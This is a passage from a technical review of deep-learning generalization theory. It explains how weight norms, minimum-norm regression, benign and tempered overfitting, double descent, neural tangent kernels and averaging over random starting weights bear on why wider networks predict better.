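Training without weight decay also does not find the smallest possible norm. In 2017, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that several norms, relative to the margin, fell as width increased to 128 units and then rose, even though the wider networks could have had smaller norms.

### Where the gain from extra units stops

For networks with one hidden layer and one output, Neyshabur and colleagues worked out in 2014 what a small weight norm means for the function. Weight decay on both layers adds a multiple of

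½ Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + vⱼ²)

to the loss. The average of two squares is at least the product of the two numbers, so this sum is at least Σⱼ ‖uⱼ‖|vⱼ|, which is the path norm. The two are equal when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have the same length. Rescaling a ReLU unit can always make them equal without changing the function. Weight decay therefore leads to the same functions as a penalty on the path norm.

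If we scale every unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, the path norm becomes Σⱼ |vⱼ|, the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. This is an ℓ1 penalty, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so weight decay on both layers favours functions that need few units. Penalising Σⱼ vⱼ² with fixed incoming weights would instead spread the function over many units. The largest-margin problem has the same structure, since *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) proves that each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal length at every KKT point. The proof is for leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero.

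The ℓ1 form also limits how much extra width can reduce the norm. The network's outputs on the n training inputs form a point in n-dimensional space. If the path norm is S, this point is a weighted average of points that each come from a single unit with path norm S. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in n dimensions is also a weighted average of at most n + 1 of them. A network with n + 1 units can therefore produce the same training outputs as any wider network, with the same path norm, so the smallest norm stops falling beyond n + 1 units.

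By this argument, the limit for a network with k outputs is nk + 1 units. For CIFAR-10, that is about half a million units, far more than the networks in the experiments had. But Lei and Xie's task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart had 13,007 images and one output, so the limit was 13,008 units, and their widest network had 262,144. Any benefit from widening a network past the limit must come from something other than a lower smallest norm. For example, the extra units might help training get closer to the smallest norm.

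### Copied features

The weight norm can also fall without any change in the learned function. If each input in the opening example appears four times, the input becomes (1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2), and gradient descent from zero finds the weights (¼, ½, ¼, ½, ¼, ½, ¼, ½). The function is the same as before, but the weight norm has halved from 2.24 to 1.12. In general, using k copies of every feature divides the weight norm by √k and leaves every prediction unchanged, so enough copies can make the norm arbitrarily small.

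Copying does not change the bound Br/√n, because it also multiplies the input length r by √k, which exactly cancels the fall in B. Wei and colleagues make a related point in contrasting networks with linear models, where adding features lengthens the inputs, so the bound may rise even as the weight norm falls.

The same thing can happen inside a network. If we replace each hidden unit with k identical copies and divide their outgoing weights by k, the function does not change, but the Frobenius norm of V falls by a factor of √k and that of U rises by the same factor. The product of the two norms stays the same, and so does the path norm. A fall in ‖V‖_F alone is therefore not evidence that a wider network has learned a simpler function, whereas copying cannot explain a fall in the path norm.

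The 2018 measurements by Neyshabur, Li and colleagues pass this test. Copying units makes the capacity and impact of each unit fall exactly as 1/√h if the change is spread evenly between the two layers, which leaves Σ αⱼβⱼ unchanged. In the trained networks both fell faster, so the wider networks did more than repeat the units of the narrower ones.

### Estimating the preference in trained networks

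Since theory covers only simple networks, *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* proposes measuring the preference directly. The method treats the trained weights as if they minimised the training loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, so the remaining gradient of the training loss can be used to estimate the penalty's strength.

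The method recovered known penalties in deep ReLU networks, except when the penalties were very weak or very strong. It also recovered the effect of early stopping in linear regression, which theory predicts is equivalent to a penalty on the squared weights that weakens the longer training runs. A variant that compares each update with the path of gradient flow recovered an effect of finite step size, which separately restricts wide networks.

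Dropout was harder to describe as a penalty on the squared weights. In networks trained on MNIST with dropout, the estimated penalty was generally smaller at larger widths, but it accounted for only a small part of the remaining gradient. Retraining the networks with this penalty instead of dropout did not reproduce their test performance.

The method also cannot detect the preference in the opening example. At (1, 2), the training error and its gradient are both zero, so the estimated penalty is zero, even though gradient descent converged to the shortest of infinitely many solutions. For networks that interpolate, a small estimate is therefore not evidence that training had no preference.

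### Gradient descent with weight decay

Weight decay makes the preference for small weights explicit. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent on squared error with weight decay passes close to weights that fit the training set perfectly. While it stays near them, the training loss is at most of the order of the squared step size. The theorem covers many smooth architectures, but not ReLU networks, and requires a layer with more than nk weights.

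It also assumes that the perfect fits form a barrier between the starting weights and a small region around zero, so that weights shrinking towards zero must pass close to a perfect fit. This is true in the opening example, where the perfect fits form a line that divides the plane in two. But each additional training example usually removes one dimension from the set of perfect fits. With three weights and two training examples, the perfect fits form a line in three-dimensional space, and a path can easily go around a line. The assumption is therefore unlikely to hold for ordinary training sets.

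Wang and colleagues divide the input space into cells, each containing one training example, and bound the squared test error by three terms. The first measures how well the training answers represent the true function across their cells, and the second measures how well the network fits those answers. The third measures how much the network's output varies within each cell, and it can remain large even when the network fits every example. The division into three terms holds without the barrier, but their bound on the second term requires it.

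This offers an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but predicts new data well only much later. If the weights stay near a perfect fit for long enough after the fitting error falls, continued weight decay can reduce the variation within the cells, provided that scaling down a layer's weights scales down its output almost proportionally. The explanation concerns training time and does not compare networks of different widths.

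## Why minimum-norm regression can improve as features are added

In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero converges to the shortest weight vector that fits every training example. This vector can still predict badly, but the model is simple enough that we can calculate its test error exactly. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues did so for several kinds of data in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019). Adding features makes the predictions worse in some of these cases, while in others the largest model predicts best.

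### Independent features of equal size

Suppose each input has P features that are independent of each other, with mean zero and variance 1. The answer is w*·x plus noise of variance s², where the true weights w* have squared length r². (Here r² measures the strength of the signal, not the length of the inputs.) The model has one weight per feature, so P is also its number of parameters. Let g = P/n. The excess error is the expected squared error on a new input minus the unavoidable s². As P and n grow with g fixed, it approaches

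s² · g/(1 − g) for g < 1, and

r² · (1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g > 1.

When g < 1, a single weight vector fits best, and it is correct on average, so all the error is variance. When n is much larger than P, the noise adds about s²/n of error per weight, or s²g in total. As P approaches n, the training inputs hardly vary in some directions. Fitting the noise then requires very large weights in those directions, so the error grows without limit.

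Above g = 1, the term with r² is bias. The shortest solution is a weighted sum of the n training inputs, so it lies in an n-dimensional subspace of the P-dimensional space. With independent features of equal size, no direction is special, so this subspace contains on average a share n/P = 1/g of the squared length of w*, and the solution misses the remaining 1 − 1/g.

The term with s² is variance, and it falls as features are added. When P is far above n, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each has a squared length of about P. To match noise of size ε on one example, the solution adds ε/P times that example's input to the weights. That input has an inner product of only about √P with a new input, so the prediction for the new input changes by about ε/√P. Over n examples, these changes have a total variance of about s²n/P, or s²/g. The exact term, s²/(g − 1), accounts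 for the training inputs not being exactly perpendicular.

For r² = s² = 1, the formula gives the following values. The last column follows from a companion formula for the fitted weights.

| g = P/n | Bias | Variance | Excess error | Squared length of the fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
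| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.21 |

The error falls a second time after g = 1, but in this example it never drops below r² = 1, the excess error of a predictor that always outputs zero. It approaches 1 only because the fitted weights shrink towards zero.

A stronger signal helps a little. With r² = 5 and s² = 1, the large model beats the zero predictor once g exceeds 1.25. Its error reaches a minimum of 3.5 at g ≈ 1.8, then rises towards 5. Between g = 1.8 and g = 10, the squared length of the weights falls from 4.0 to 0.6 while the error rises from 3.5 to 4.6, so a falling norm does not guarantee better predictions. A model with half as many features as examples has an error of only 1. A well-chosen ridge penalty (weight decay in linear regression) gives a lower error than the minimum-norm solution at every g.

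### Features that carry signal

The formula keeps r² fixed as P grows, so each value of P is a different problem, with the same signal spread over a different number of features. But widening a network leaves the task unchanged, and the extra units can represent parts of the signal that the other units don't.

Hastie and colleagues modelled this by assuming that the answer also depends on features the model does not yet have. These missing features act as additional noise, and each feature added turns some of that noise into usable signal. Suppose the share of the signal still missing is (1 + g)^(−1.5), with r² = 5 and s² = 1. Their formula then gives a minimum error of about 4.9 for g < 1 and a slightly lower minimum of about 4.3 in the overparameterised range, g > 1. The second minimum is at g ≈ 3.5, and the error rises towards 5 as g increases further. With a tuned ridge penalty, the best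 model in this setting has about as many features as examples.

Adding features helps more when they are noisy measurements of a few hidden variables and the target depends on those variables, because averaging over more measurements cancels more of their noise. In this model, the error keeps falling as g increases from 1 to infinity. For very large P, the best ridge penalty is zero.

The penalty becomes unnecessary because the measurement noise has nearly the same effect. Independent noise in thousands of features adds almost the same amount to every training input's squared length and little to the inner products between inputs. A ridge penalty changes the regression equations in the same way. In one simulation, Hastie and colleagues used 20 hidden variables and 400 examples, with signal and noise of equal size in each feature. For very large P, minimum-norm regression behaves like ridge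 regression on the 20 hidden variables, with a penalty that shrinks their weights by only about 5%. It fits every noisy answer, yet predicts almost as well as a method that uses the hidden variables directly.

### The benign overfitting theorem

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when this happens in general. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, which are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the k strongest:

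r_k = (Σ λᵢ) / λ_(k+1) and R_k = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where the sums run over i > k. If m directions remain and all have equal variance, both ranks are m. If a few of them dominate, both are small.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times n. This splits the directions into k* strong ones and a long tail of weak ones. If k* is a small enough fraction of n and r₀ is at most n, then with high probability, apart from constants and terms for the confidence level,

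excess error ≤ ‖w*‖² λ₁ √(r₀/n) + s² (k*/n + n/R_k*).

The s² part also appears in a lower bound, so a better analysis cannot remove it. If k* is not a small fraction of n, the expected excess error is at least a constant share of the noise. The theorem assumes that the inputs' components along the principal directions are independent and rarely take extreme values.

The term k*/n is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The term n/R_k* is the error from fitting the noise in the weak directions. When there are many weak directions, each example has a combination of them that other examples barely share, and the solution can use it to match that example's noise. A new input has almost no overlap with this combination, so the noise barely affects its prediction. Bartlett and colleagues describe the weak directions as places where the label noise can be hidden. Hiding it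 requires far more weak directions than examples, so overparameterisation is essential.

With 20 hidden variables, 400 examples and 40,000 features, 20 directions have variance 2,001 and 39,980 have variance 1. Then k*/n is 0.05 and n/R_k* is 0.01, so the noise does little harm. The ratio r₀/n is 0.1, so the weak directions together do not overwhelm the strong ones. For independent features of equal variance, r₀ equals the number of features, P, so r₀/n is not small. A large P still limits the harm from noise in that case, but the signal is lost too.

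If the covariance stays the same as n grows, overfitting is benign for only a narrow range of data. When the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/(k^α · ln^β(k + 1)), overfitting is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1, so that the eigenvalues decay just fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are easier to satisfy if the number of features can grow faster than n. In that case, a little independent noise in every feature makes overfitting benign even if the original eigenvalues decay exponentially, provided that the total variance of the noise is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

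The theorem covers solutions that minimise the ordinary (Euclidean) length of the weight vector, but other training procedures favour solutions that are small in other norms. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to solutions with the smallest ℓp norm for any p above 1. It also finds that whether overfitting is benign can depend strongly on whether the data are Gaussian, even for the well-studied ℓ1 norm.

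### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Most data have a fixed number of dimensions, however many examples we collect. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) therefore classifies methods by what happens to their error as the number of examples, n, grows while the task stays the same. The paper analyses kernel regression, which is linear regression on a possibly infinite set of features. The calculation uses only the inner products between examples' feature vectors, which are given by a function called the kernel.

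| Overfitting | Limit of the excess error | Kernel regression that behaves this way |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Zero | Any fixed positive ridge penalty, or no penalty and eigenvalues whose sum is only just finite |
| Tempered | Positive but finite | No penalty and eigenvalues that decay as i^(−α) |
| Catastrophic | Infinite, or no better than guessing in classification | No penalty and eigenvalues that decay faster than any power of i, as with the Gaussian kernel |

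In the tempered case, the excess error approaches (α − 1)s². For the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks, on inputs from a d-dimensional sphere, α is 1 + 1/d, so the excess is s²/d. In ten dimensions, fitting the noise adds a tenth of the noise variance to the error. These results come from an approximate error formula that treats the features as Gaussian, but the formula agreed closely with simulations.

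Trained networks also turned out to be tempered. Mallinar and colleagues trained wide convolutional networks to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, with some labels flipped. When the networks fitted every label, their error on clean test labels levelled off above zero as n grew, and it was higher when more labels were flipped. On house-number images of the digits 0 and 1, stopping training early brought the error close to zero, while training to interpolation left it roughly proportional to the share of flipped labels.

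Proofs of benign overfitting in networks mostly require far more dimensions than image data have. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) reviews a result for one-hidden-layer networks trained on a constant function with flipped labels. Overfitting is benign if the input dimension d is at least of order n² ln n, where n is the number of training examples, but only tempered in one dimension. For CIFAR-10, n² ln n is about 27 billion, while d is 3,072. Benign overfitting therefore poorly explains why image networks tolerate wrong labels. However, when few labels are wrong, tempered overfitting also adds little test error.

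### When infinitely many random features are best

None of these results compares widths on a fixed task. Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) did so in *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning* for random features, the outputs of a random hidden layer that stays fixed while the output weights are trained. The width h is then the number of features. They proved that with the best ridge penalty for each width, the expected test error never rises as h or n grows. It strictly falls if the features can capture any of the target function, so infinite width is best. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues had proved this only for inputs that vary equally in all directions.

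Adding features can improve minimum-norm regression because the inner product of two inputs' features is an average over h random units. At finite width, this average is a noisy estimate of the infinite-width kernel, and more units make it more accurate. The total amount that the model can learn, summed over the principal directions, is at most min(n, h). Once h exceeds n, extra features do not raise this limit, but they bring the way the model divides its learning among the directions closer to that of the infinite-width kernel.

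The theorem follows rigorously from a formula for the test error, but Simon and colleagues derived that formula by non-rigorous methods, again treating the features as Gaussian. The formula's predictions closely matched experiments with random ReLU features on 256 CIFAR-10 images. The theorem guarantees an improvement only when the penalty is tuned. Without a penalty, the error still peaks near h = n.

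A separate theorem covers how closely an infinitely wide model should fit its examples. Suppose the kernel's eigenvalues decay as i^(−α) and the squared coefficients of the target function along the same directions decay as i^(−β). As n grows, the best ratio of training error to test error goes to zero exactly when

relative noise ≤ (β − α) / (α(α − 1)),

where the relative noise is the noise variance divided by the test error that the unpenalised model would have without noise. With α = 1.5 and β = 1.8, the limit is 0.4. Below it, any sizeable penalty makes predictions worse, even though the labels contain some noise. Simon and colleagues call this obligatory overfitting.

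The theorem requires the noise to shrink with the error as n grows. If the noise stays fixed, it eventually outweighs the signal left to learn, and fitting the noise does harm, as in the tempered case. Simon and colleagues tested a convolutional kernel on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Almost exact fitting gave the lowest test error on the original labels, but a looser fit was better after they added label noise.

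### Whether double descent mixes two kinds of complexity

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that curves like these do not contradict the classical trade-off. Belkin and colleagues had also found double descent outside neural networks, including in decision trees, which sort inputs into groups and predict the average answer in each. They added parameters first by growing a single tree until it could grow no further, then by averaging more and more full-grown trees. Curth and colleagues varied tree size and the number of trees separately on 10,000 MNIST images. As the trees grew, the error followed a U-shaped curve or levelled off, and adding trees only lowered it. The peak appeared where the experiment switched from growing a tree to adding more trees, and switching earlier moved or removed the peak.

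Linear regression contains a similar switch, although it is harder to see. Once P exceeds n, minimum-norm regression is equivalent to finding the n directions that the training inputs span, without using the labels, and then fitting one weight per direction. Adding features therefore raises the number of fitted weights only until P = n. After that, the number stays at n and more features only improve the directions. Curth and colleagues moved the peak in test error away from P = n by using fewer than n directions. They also produced several peaks by alternating between adding fitted weights and adding features that only improve the directions.

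They then replaced the parameter count with an effective number of parameters. Linear regression predicts a weighted sum of the training labels, f(x) = Σ aᵢ(x) yᵢ, and the effective number is

n × the average of Σ aᵢ(x)² over a set of inputs.

For a method that averages the labels of the k nearest examples, this number is n/k. An interpolating model returns each example's own label on the training inputs, so the number there is always n. On new inputs it can change, and it fell as features were added beyond P = n. The double-descent curves for trees and regression became U-shaped when plotted against this number.

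The argument corrects the interpretation of double descent without disputing that extra features lower the test error. In linear regression, the effective number of parameters on new inputs is the variance multiplied by n/s², so saying that this number falls restates that the variance falls. For independent features of equal size, it is n/(g − 1), which falls from 10n at g = 1.1 to n/9 at g = 10. The variance falls because the solution spreads the noise over more directions.

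*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) adds a reason statisticians could overlook the second descent. They often measured error on new labels for the training inputs. An interpolating model predicts the training labels exactly. The training and new labels each have noise of variance s², so this error is 2s² however many parameters the model has.

Researchers disagree about the right measure of complexity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the data determine. It argues that this measure rises up to interpolation and then falls, in both linear models and neural networks. Curth and colleagues had earlier objected to a related measure, based on the curvature of the training loss, because in linear regression it does not fall once P exceeds n.

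### Networks that learn their features

In all these models, the features are fixed before training. Hastie and colleagues warn that the link to neural networks holds only when training barely moves the weights, and that learning the features could change the results considerably.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, extended the effective number of parameters to trained networks. Each small step of gradient descent on squared error changes the predictions almost linearly, so adding up the steps approximates each prediction as a weighted sum of training labels. They applied this approximation to one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of increasing width, trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As in regression, the double descent in test error coincided with a growing difference between the effective numbers of parameters on training and test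 inputs. These measurements on particular networks do not prove that widening a network lowers its variance.

Yu (2025), in *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting*, proves that the test error of deep networks trained with a path-norm penalty falls, rises and falls again as the networks get wider. The peak has a different cause from the one in regression, because the penalty is strong enough to keep noise from mattering at any width. Networks below the threshold need such a strong penalty to achieve this that it shrinks their outputs too far. The theorem applies to a particular schedule of explicit regularisation, so it does not explain the peak in networks trained without a penalty.

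*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives a partial counterpart to "more is better" for learned features. It samples the weights at random instead of training them by gradient descent, giving higher probability to weights that fit the data better. An infinitely wide network of this kind can learn a function from a number of examples polynomial in the input dimension exactly when some network of polynomial width can compute that function accurately. Infinite width therefore does not make a learnable function unlearnable, but the theorem does not show whether it lowers the error for a given number of examples.

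With gradient descent, the effect of width can depend on when training stops. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analysed one-hidden-layer networks with both layers trained on noisy labels that depend on a single direction of the input. Their method, from statistical physics, replaces the network's random errors with Gaussian ones. When the output weights start small, the network learns the relevant direction in a time that does not depend on the width h, with almost no generalization gap. Serious overfitting begins only after a time proportional to h, so doubling the width roughly doubles the time in which training can safely stop. If training continues until the network fits all the noise, the network loses the direction it had learned, and its test error rises to that of a kernel method with fixed features.

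## The infinite-width limit and the randomness of the starting weights

With fixed random features, minimum-norm regression can improve as h grows because averages over the h units become less noisy. Training a network also changes its features, but a similar explanation could still hold if very wide networks approach a definite limit and narrower ones differ from it mainly by noise. Whether the features still change in that limit depends on how the weights and step sizes scale with h.

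### How far each unit moves

Consider a network with one output in which training changes only the hidden layer:

f(x) = (1/√h) Σ aⱼ max(uⱼ·x, 0).

Each aⱼ is a random sign that stays fixed. The entries of each uⱼ start as independent random numbers with variance 1, and every input has length 1. Before training, the units' contributions largely cancel, so the output's size is near 1 at any width.

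Suppose training has to change the output on some input by about 1. Moving one unit's weights by a distance β changes the output by at most β/√h. If all h units move in a helpful direction, the total change is about β√h, so β only has to be about 1/√h. Each unit moves less in a wider network because more units contribute to the change. The Frobenius distance for the whole layer is also β√h, which is about 1 at any width.

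This partly explains the falling unit capacities that Neyshabur and colleagues measured in 2018, but the capacities fell faster than the 1/√h rate it predicts.

In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) measured how far the weights moved in deeper networks. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers of width h on 128 MNIST images for about 131,000 steps. Relative to their starting norms, the first and last layers moved by about 1/√h and the middle layers by about 1/h. The middle layers moved relatively less because they have h² weights, so their starting norm grows faster with width.

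### Training as kernel regression

Such small movements make a wide network almost linear in its weights. A ReLU unit's output is linear in uⱼ as long as the unit stays on, or stays off, for the given input. Moving uⱼ by 1/√h can switch the unit only if uⱼ·x started within 1/√h of zero, which is true of about one unit in √h. For the other units, the gradient of the output with respect to uⱼ stays the same throughout training. As h grows, training therefore approaches linear regression with these gradients as the features.

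With squared error, each small step of gradient descent changes the prediction on an input x in proportion to

Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where K(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights. This is the neural tangent kernel. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that it is random at finite width, but that in the infinite-width limit it approaches a fixed function and stays constant during training. For the network above, K(x, x′) is x·x′ times the share of units that are on for both inputs. If θ is the angle between the inputs, the limit is

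K(x, x′) = x·x′ (π − θ) / (2π).

With a constant kernel, training becomes minimum-norm regression on a fixed set of features. The network converges to its starting function plus the smallest correction that fits that function's errors on the training data. Lee and colleagues proved that if the step size is below a threshold, a network of any depth and large enough width h stays within about 1/√h of its linear approximation throughout training.

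### Guarantees for very wide networks

The kernel limit leads to a bound that does not depend on width. Let H be the n × n matrix of kernel values K(xᵢ, xⱼ) between training inputs, and y the list of training labels. If the starting outputs are close to zero, the smallest weight change that fits the labels in the linear model has squared length yᵀH⁻¹y. Since about half the units are on for any input, the gradient features have squared length ½. Substituting the two lengths for B and r in the linear bound Br/√n gives a Rademacher complexity of √(yᵀH⁻¹y / 2n). The general bound doubles this complexity.

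Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved this for networks trained by gradient descent. For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes by at most as much as the score does, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ √(2 yᵀH⁻¹y / n) + O(√(ln(n/λδ) / n)),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. Apart from terms of order 1/√n and logarithms, the bound can be calculated from the training data alone, without training a network.

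The labels affect the bound because H⁻¹ gives more weight to the parts of y that lie along eigenvectors of H with small eigenvalues. Gradient descent is also slowest to fit these parts. On pairs of categories from MNIST and CIFAR, the true labels lay mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels were spread almost evenly across the eigenvectors. This explains why networks take longer to fit random labels. As Arora and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones, the main term of the bound closely followed the trend in test error.

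The proof requires a width that is polynomial in n, 1/λ and 1/δ, as well as small starting weights. Their related theorem on training speed requires a width of at least the order of n⁷/λ⁴. With 10,000 examples, that is more than 10²⁸ units. Above the required width, the bound is the same for every network. It is therefore consistent with very wide networks generalizing well, but it does not predict that widening them further helps.

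In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) object that λ tends to zero as the number of examples n grows. They assume instead that a model linear in the gradient features can separate the classes with a margin γ. For deep ReLU networks with ℓ hidden layers, they prove a bound on the test loss of order ℓ⁶/(γ²n), ignoring logarithmic factors. This bound shrinks faster with n than the usual 1/√n, and the required width of about ℓ¹⁶/γ⁸ grows only logarithmically with n. But with three hidden layers and γ = 0.1, that width is about 4 × 10¹⁵ units.

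In *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018) assumed that a small network with p hidden units and smooth activations can approximate the function to be learned with an expected loss of OPT on new data. They proved that stochastic gradient descent on a ReLU network with one hidden layer then achieves an average expected loss of at most OPT + ε, provided that the width h exceeds some polynomial in p, the number of outputs k and 1/ε. For common smooth activations, the number of examples needed is a polynomial in k, p and ln h, divided by ε². Squaring the width only doubles ln h, so extra units require very little extra data.

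They suggest that width lowers test error because a wider network meets the theorem's condition for larger and more complex target networks, which may have a lower OPT. However, test error also fell with width in a 2014 experiment by Neyshabur and colleagues in which a small network supplied the labels and so already predicted them perfectly.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also proved a guarantee for networks with two hidden layers whose weights move too far from their starting values for the linear approximation to hold. The guarantee requires a training algorithm with added noise and an explicit penalty that spreads the weight over many units.

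### Limits in which features still change

The network becomes linear because of how its output scales with h, not because of width alone. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call training lazy when a model behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. They show that almost any model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. The larger the constant, the less the weights have to move to fit the data.

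For a network with one hidden layer, let s be the factor in front of the sum over units, 1/√h in the example above. Chizat and colleagues bounded a measure of how far training departs from the linear approximation by a constant times

1/√h + 1/(hs).

Both terms vanish as h grows if s = 1/√h, but the second term stays at 1 if s = 1/h. In the second case, the output is an average over units, so moving one unit by β changes the output by about β/h. To change the output by 1, the units must each move by about 1, however many there are. The step size must grow in proportion to h to keep training at the same speed.

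This gives the mean-field limit, in which an infinitely wide network is a probability distribution over the weights of a single unit. Training gradually changes this distribution. A network of finite width h behaves roughly like h units drawn from it. *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) notes that this limit is arguably a more realistic model of practical networks than the kernel limit.

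Maximal-update scaling extends the idea to deeper networks by setting each layer's starting weights and step size so that the features in every layer change by an amount that does not shrink with width. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, within a broad family of scalings, every stable and nontrivial limit either learns features or reduces to a kernel method, but not both. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features, and suggests that the kernel limit is not the right one to study.

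Experiments also suggest that practical networks are not lazy. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks predicted less accurately when trained lazily, and no better than some classical linear methods. They also trained one-hidden-layer networks on 100-dimensional inputs whose labels came from a network with only three units. Test error rose as they made the starting weights larger, which makes training lazier. A network that learns features can turn its units towards the three relevant directions, while a lazy one has to combine units that mostly point elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 accuracies of 96% for a standard residual network and 77% for an infinitely wide network in the kernel limit, although differences in architecture and training probably explain part of the gap.

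The two kinds of limit also differ in which solution training selects. In the kernel limit, gradient flow reaches the perfect fit nearest to the starting weights, as does training with an extremely weak penalty on the squared distance from those weights. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, proved that for wide networks with smooth activations, this equivalence fails when features change. In their simplest example, f(x) = θ₁θ₂x is trained on the single data point x = 1, y = 1, so the perfect fits form the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1. If training starts at (2, 0), gradient flow ends near (2.06, 0.49), but the nearest perfect fit is about (2.11, 0.47). Even a tiny amount of weight decay eventually moves the weights to about (1, 1).

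All three solutions compute the same function here, but in a larger network, moving between perfect fits can change predictions on new inputs. Distance from initialisation, which several bounds use, is therefore an exact description of gradient flow's implicit bias only in the kernel limit. Whittle and colleagues propose penalising the squared length of the path the weights take during training. With exact gradient flow, this penalty is equivalent to early stopping.

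### Noise from the starting weights

At finite width, two networks with different random starting weights compute different functions after training. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) argue that wider networks generalize better mainly because these differences shrink as width grows.

The argument starts from the neural tangent kernel. At finite width, this kernel is an average over randomly chosen units, so it varies by about 1/√h between random sets of starting weights. Training changes it by only about 1/h, so most of its randomness comes from the starting weights. Since the kernel determines how the predictions change during training, the trained outputs also vary by about 1/√h. In deep networks P grows as h², so this variation scales as P^(−1/4).

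For squared error, averaging over random starts gives

expected test error = test error of the averaged network + variance from the starting weights.

The averaged network outputs the mean prediction over all random starts. The noise from the random starting weights falls as 1/√h, where h is the network's width, so the variance, which is the square of that noise, falls as 1/h. This variance is separate from the variance due to label noise, which remains even if every network starts from the same weights.

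The argument is less rigorous for classification. Noise shifts the boundary between two categories by about 1/√h, in either direction. The first-order effects of these shifts cancel on average. If the averaged network's boundary is close to the best one, the remaining effect raises the test error in proportion to the squared shift, which is again about 1/h.

With the factor 1/√h, the randomness of the starting function does not shrink as the network gets wider, and training removes its influence completely only on the training inputs. Lee and colleagues showed that predictions on new inputs therefore remain random in the infinite-width limit. To check whether this randomness mattered, Geiger and colleagues subtracted the starting function from the network's output throughout training, and their results did not change qualitatively. In the mean-field scaling, the starting function vanishes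 as h grows.

### Averaging several narrower networks

If wide networks do better because they are less noisy, averaging the outputs of several narrower networks should help about as much. Geiger and colleagues tested this by training networks with five hidden layers to tell odd from even digits. They used 10,000 MNIST images, each reduced to ten numbers, and trained 20 networks at each width from different random starting weights.

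The test error of single networks peaked at the interpolation threshold, then slowly fell. The curve fitted to these results approaches 5.4% for infinitely wide networks. It is about 1.2 percentage points above this limit at 100,000 weights and 0.2 points above it at ten million. The averages of 20 networks had almost the same test error at every width past the peak. The difference in error between a single network and the average fell roughly as predicted. The prediction was P^(−0.5), and fitting the exponent freely gave P^(−0.42).

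On CIFAR-10, averaging networks reduced test error more than widening them. Single convolutional networks with 40 to 64 filters per layer had test errors of about 28 to 33%, and the best wide networks had about 22.5%. Averaging 20 networks with 40 to 64 filters reduced the error to 19.3 to 19.5%. Near the peak, though, the networks are too noisy for averaging to help.

The averages of narrower networks did better than a very wide network. Lower noise cannot explain this, because the very wide network has little noise left. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the kernel of a narrower network changes more during training, so the network learns features that are lost in the kernel limit.

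The output noise caused by random starting weights shrinks with width at the same rate whether or not features change during training. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measured noise that scaled as about 1/√h, where h is the width, in both regimes. Averaging 20 networks also improved predictions in both.

The noise explanation may be less complete for convolutional networks. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks whose width is proportional to the number of training examples, with weights sampled at random according to how well they fit the data. Compared with infinite width, finite width mostly changed the variance of the predictions in fully connected networks, but in convolutional networks it could also change the average prediction substantially.

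### Agreement across widths

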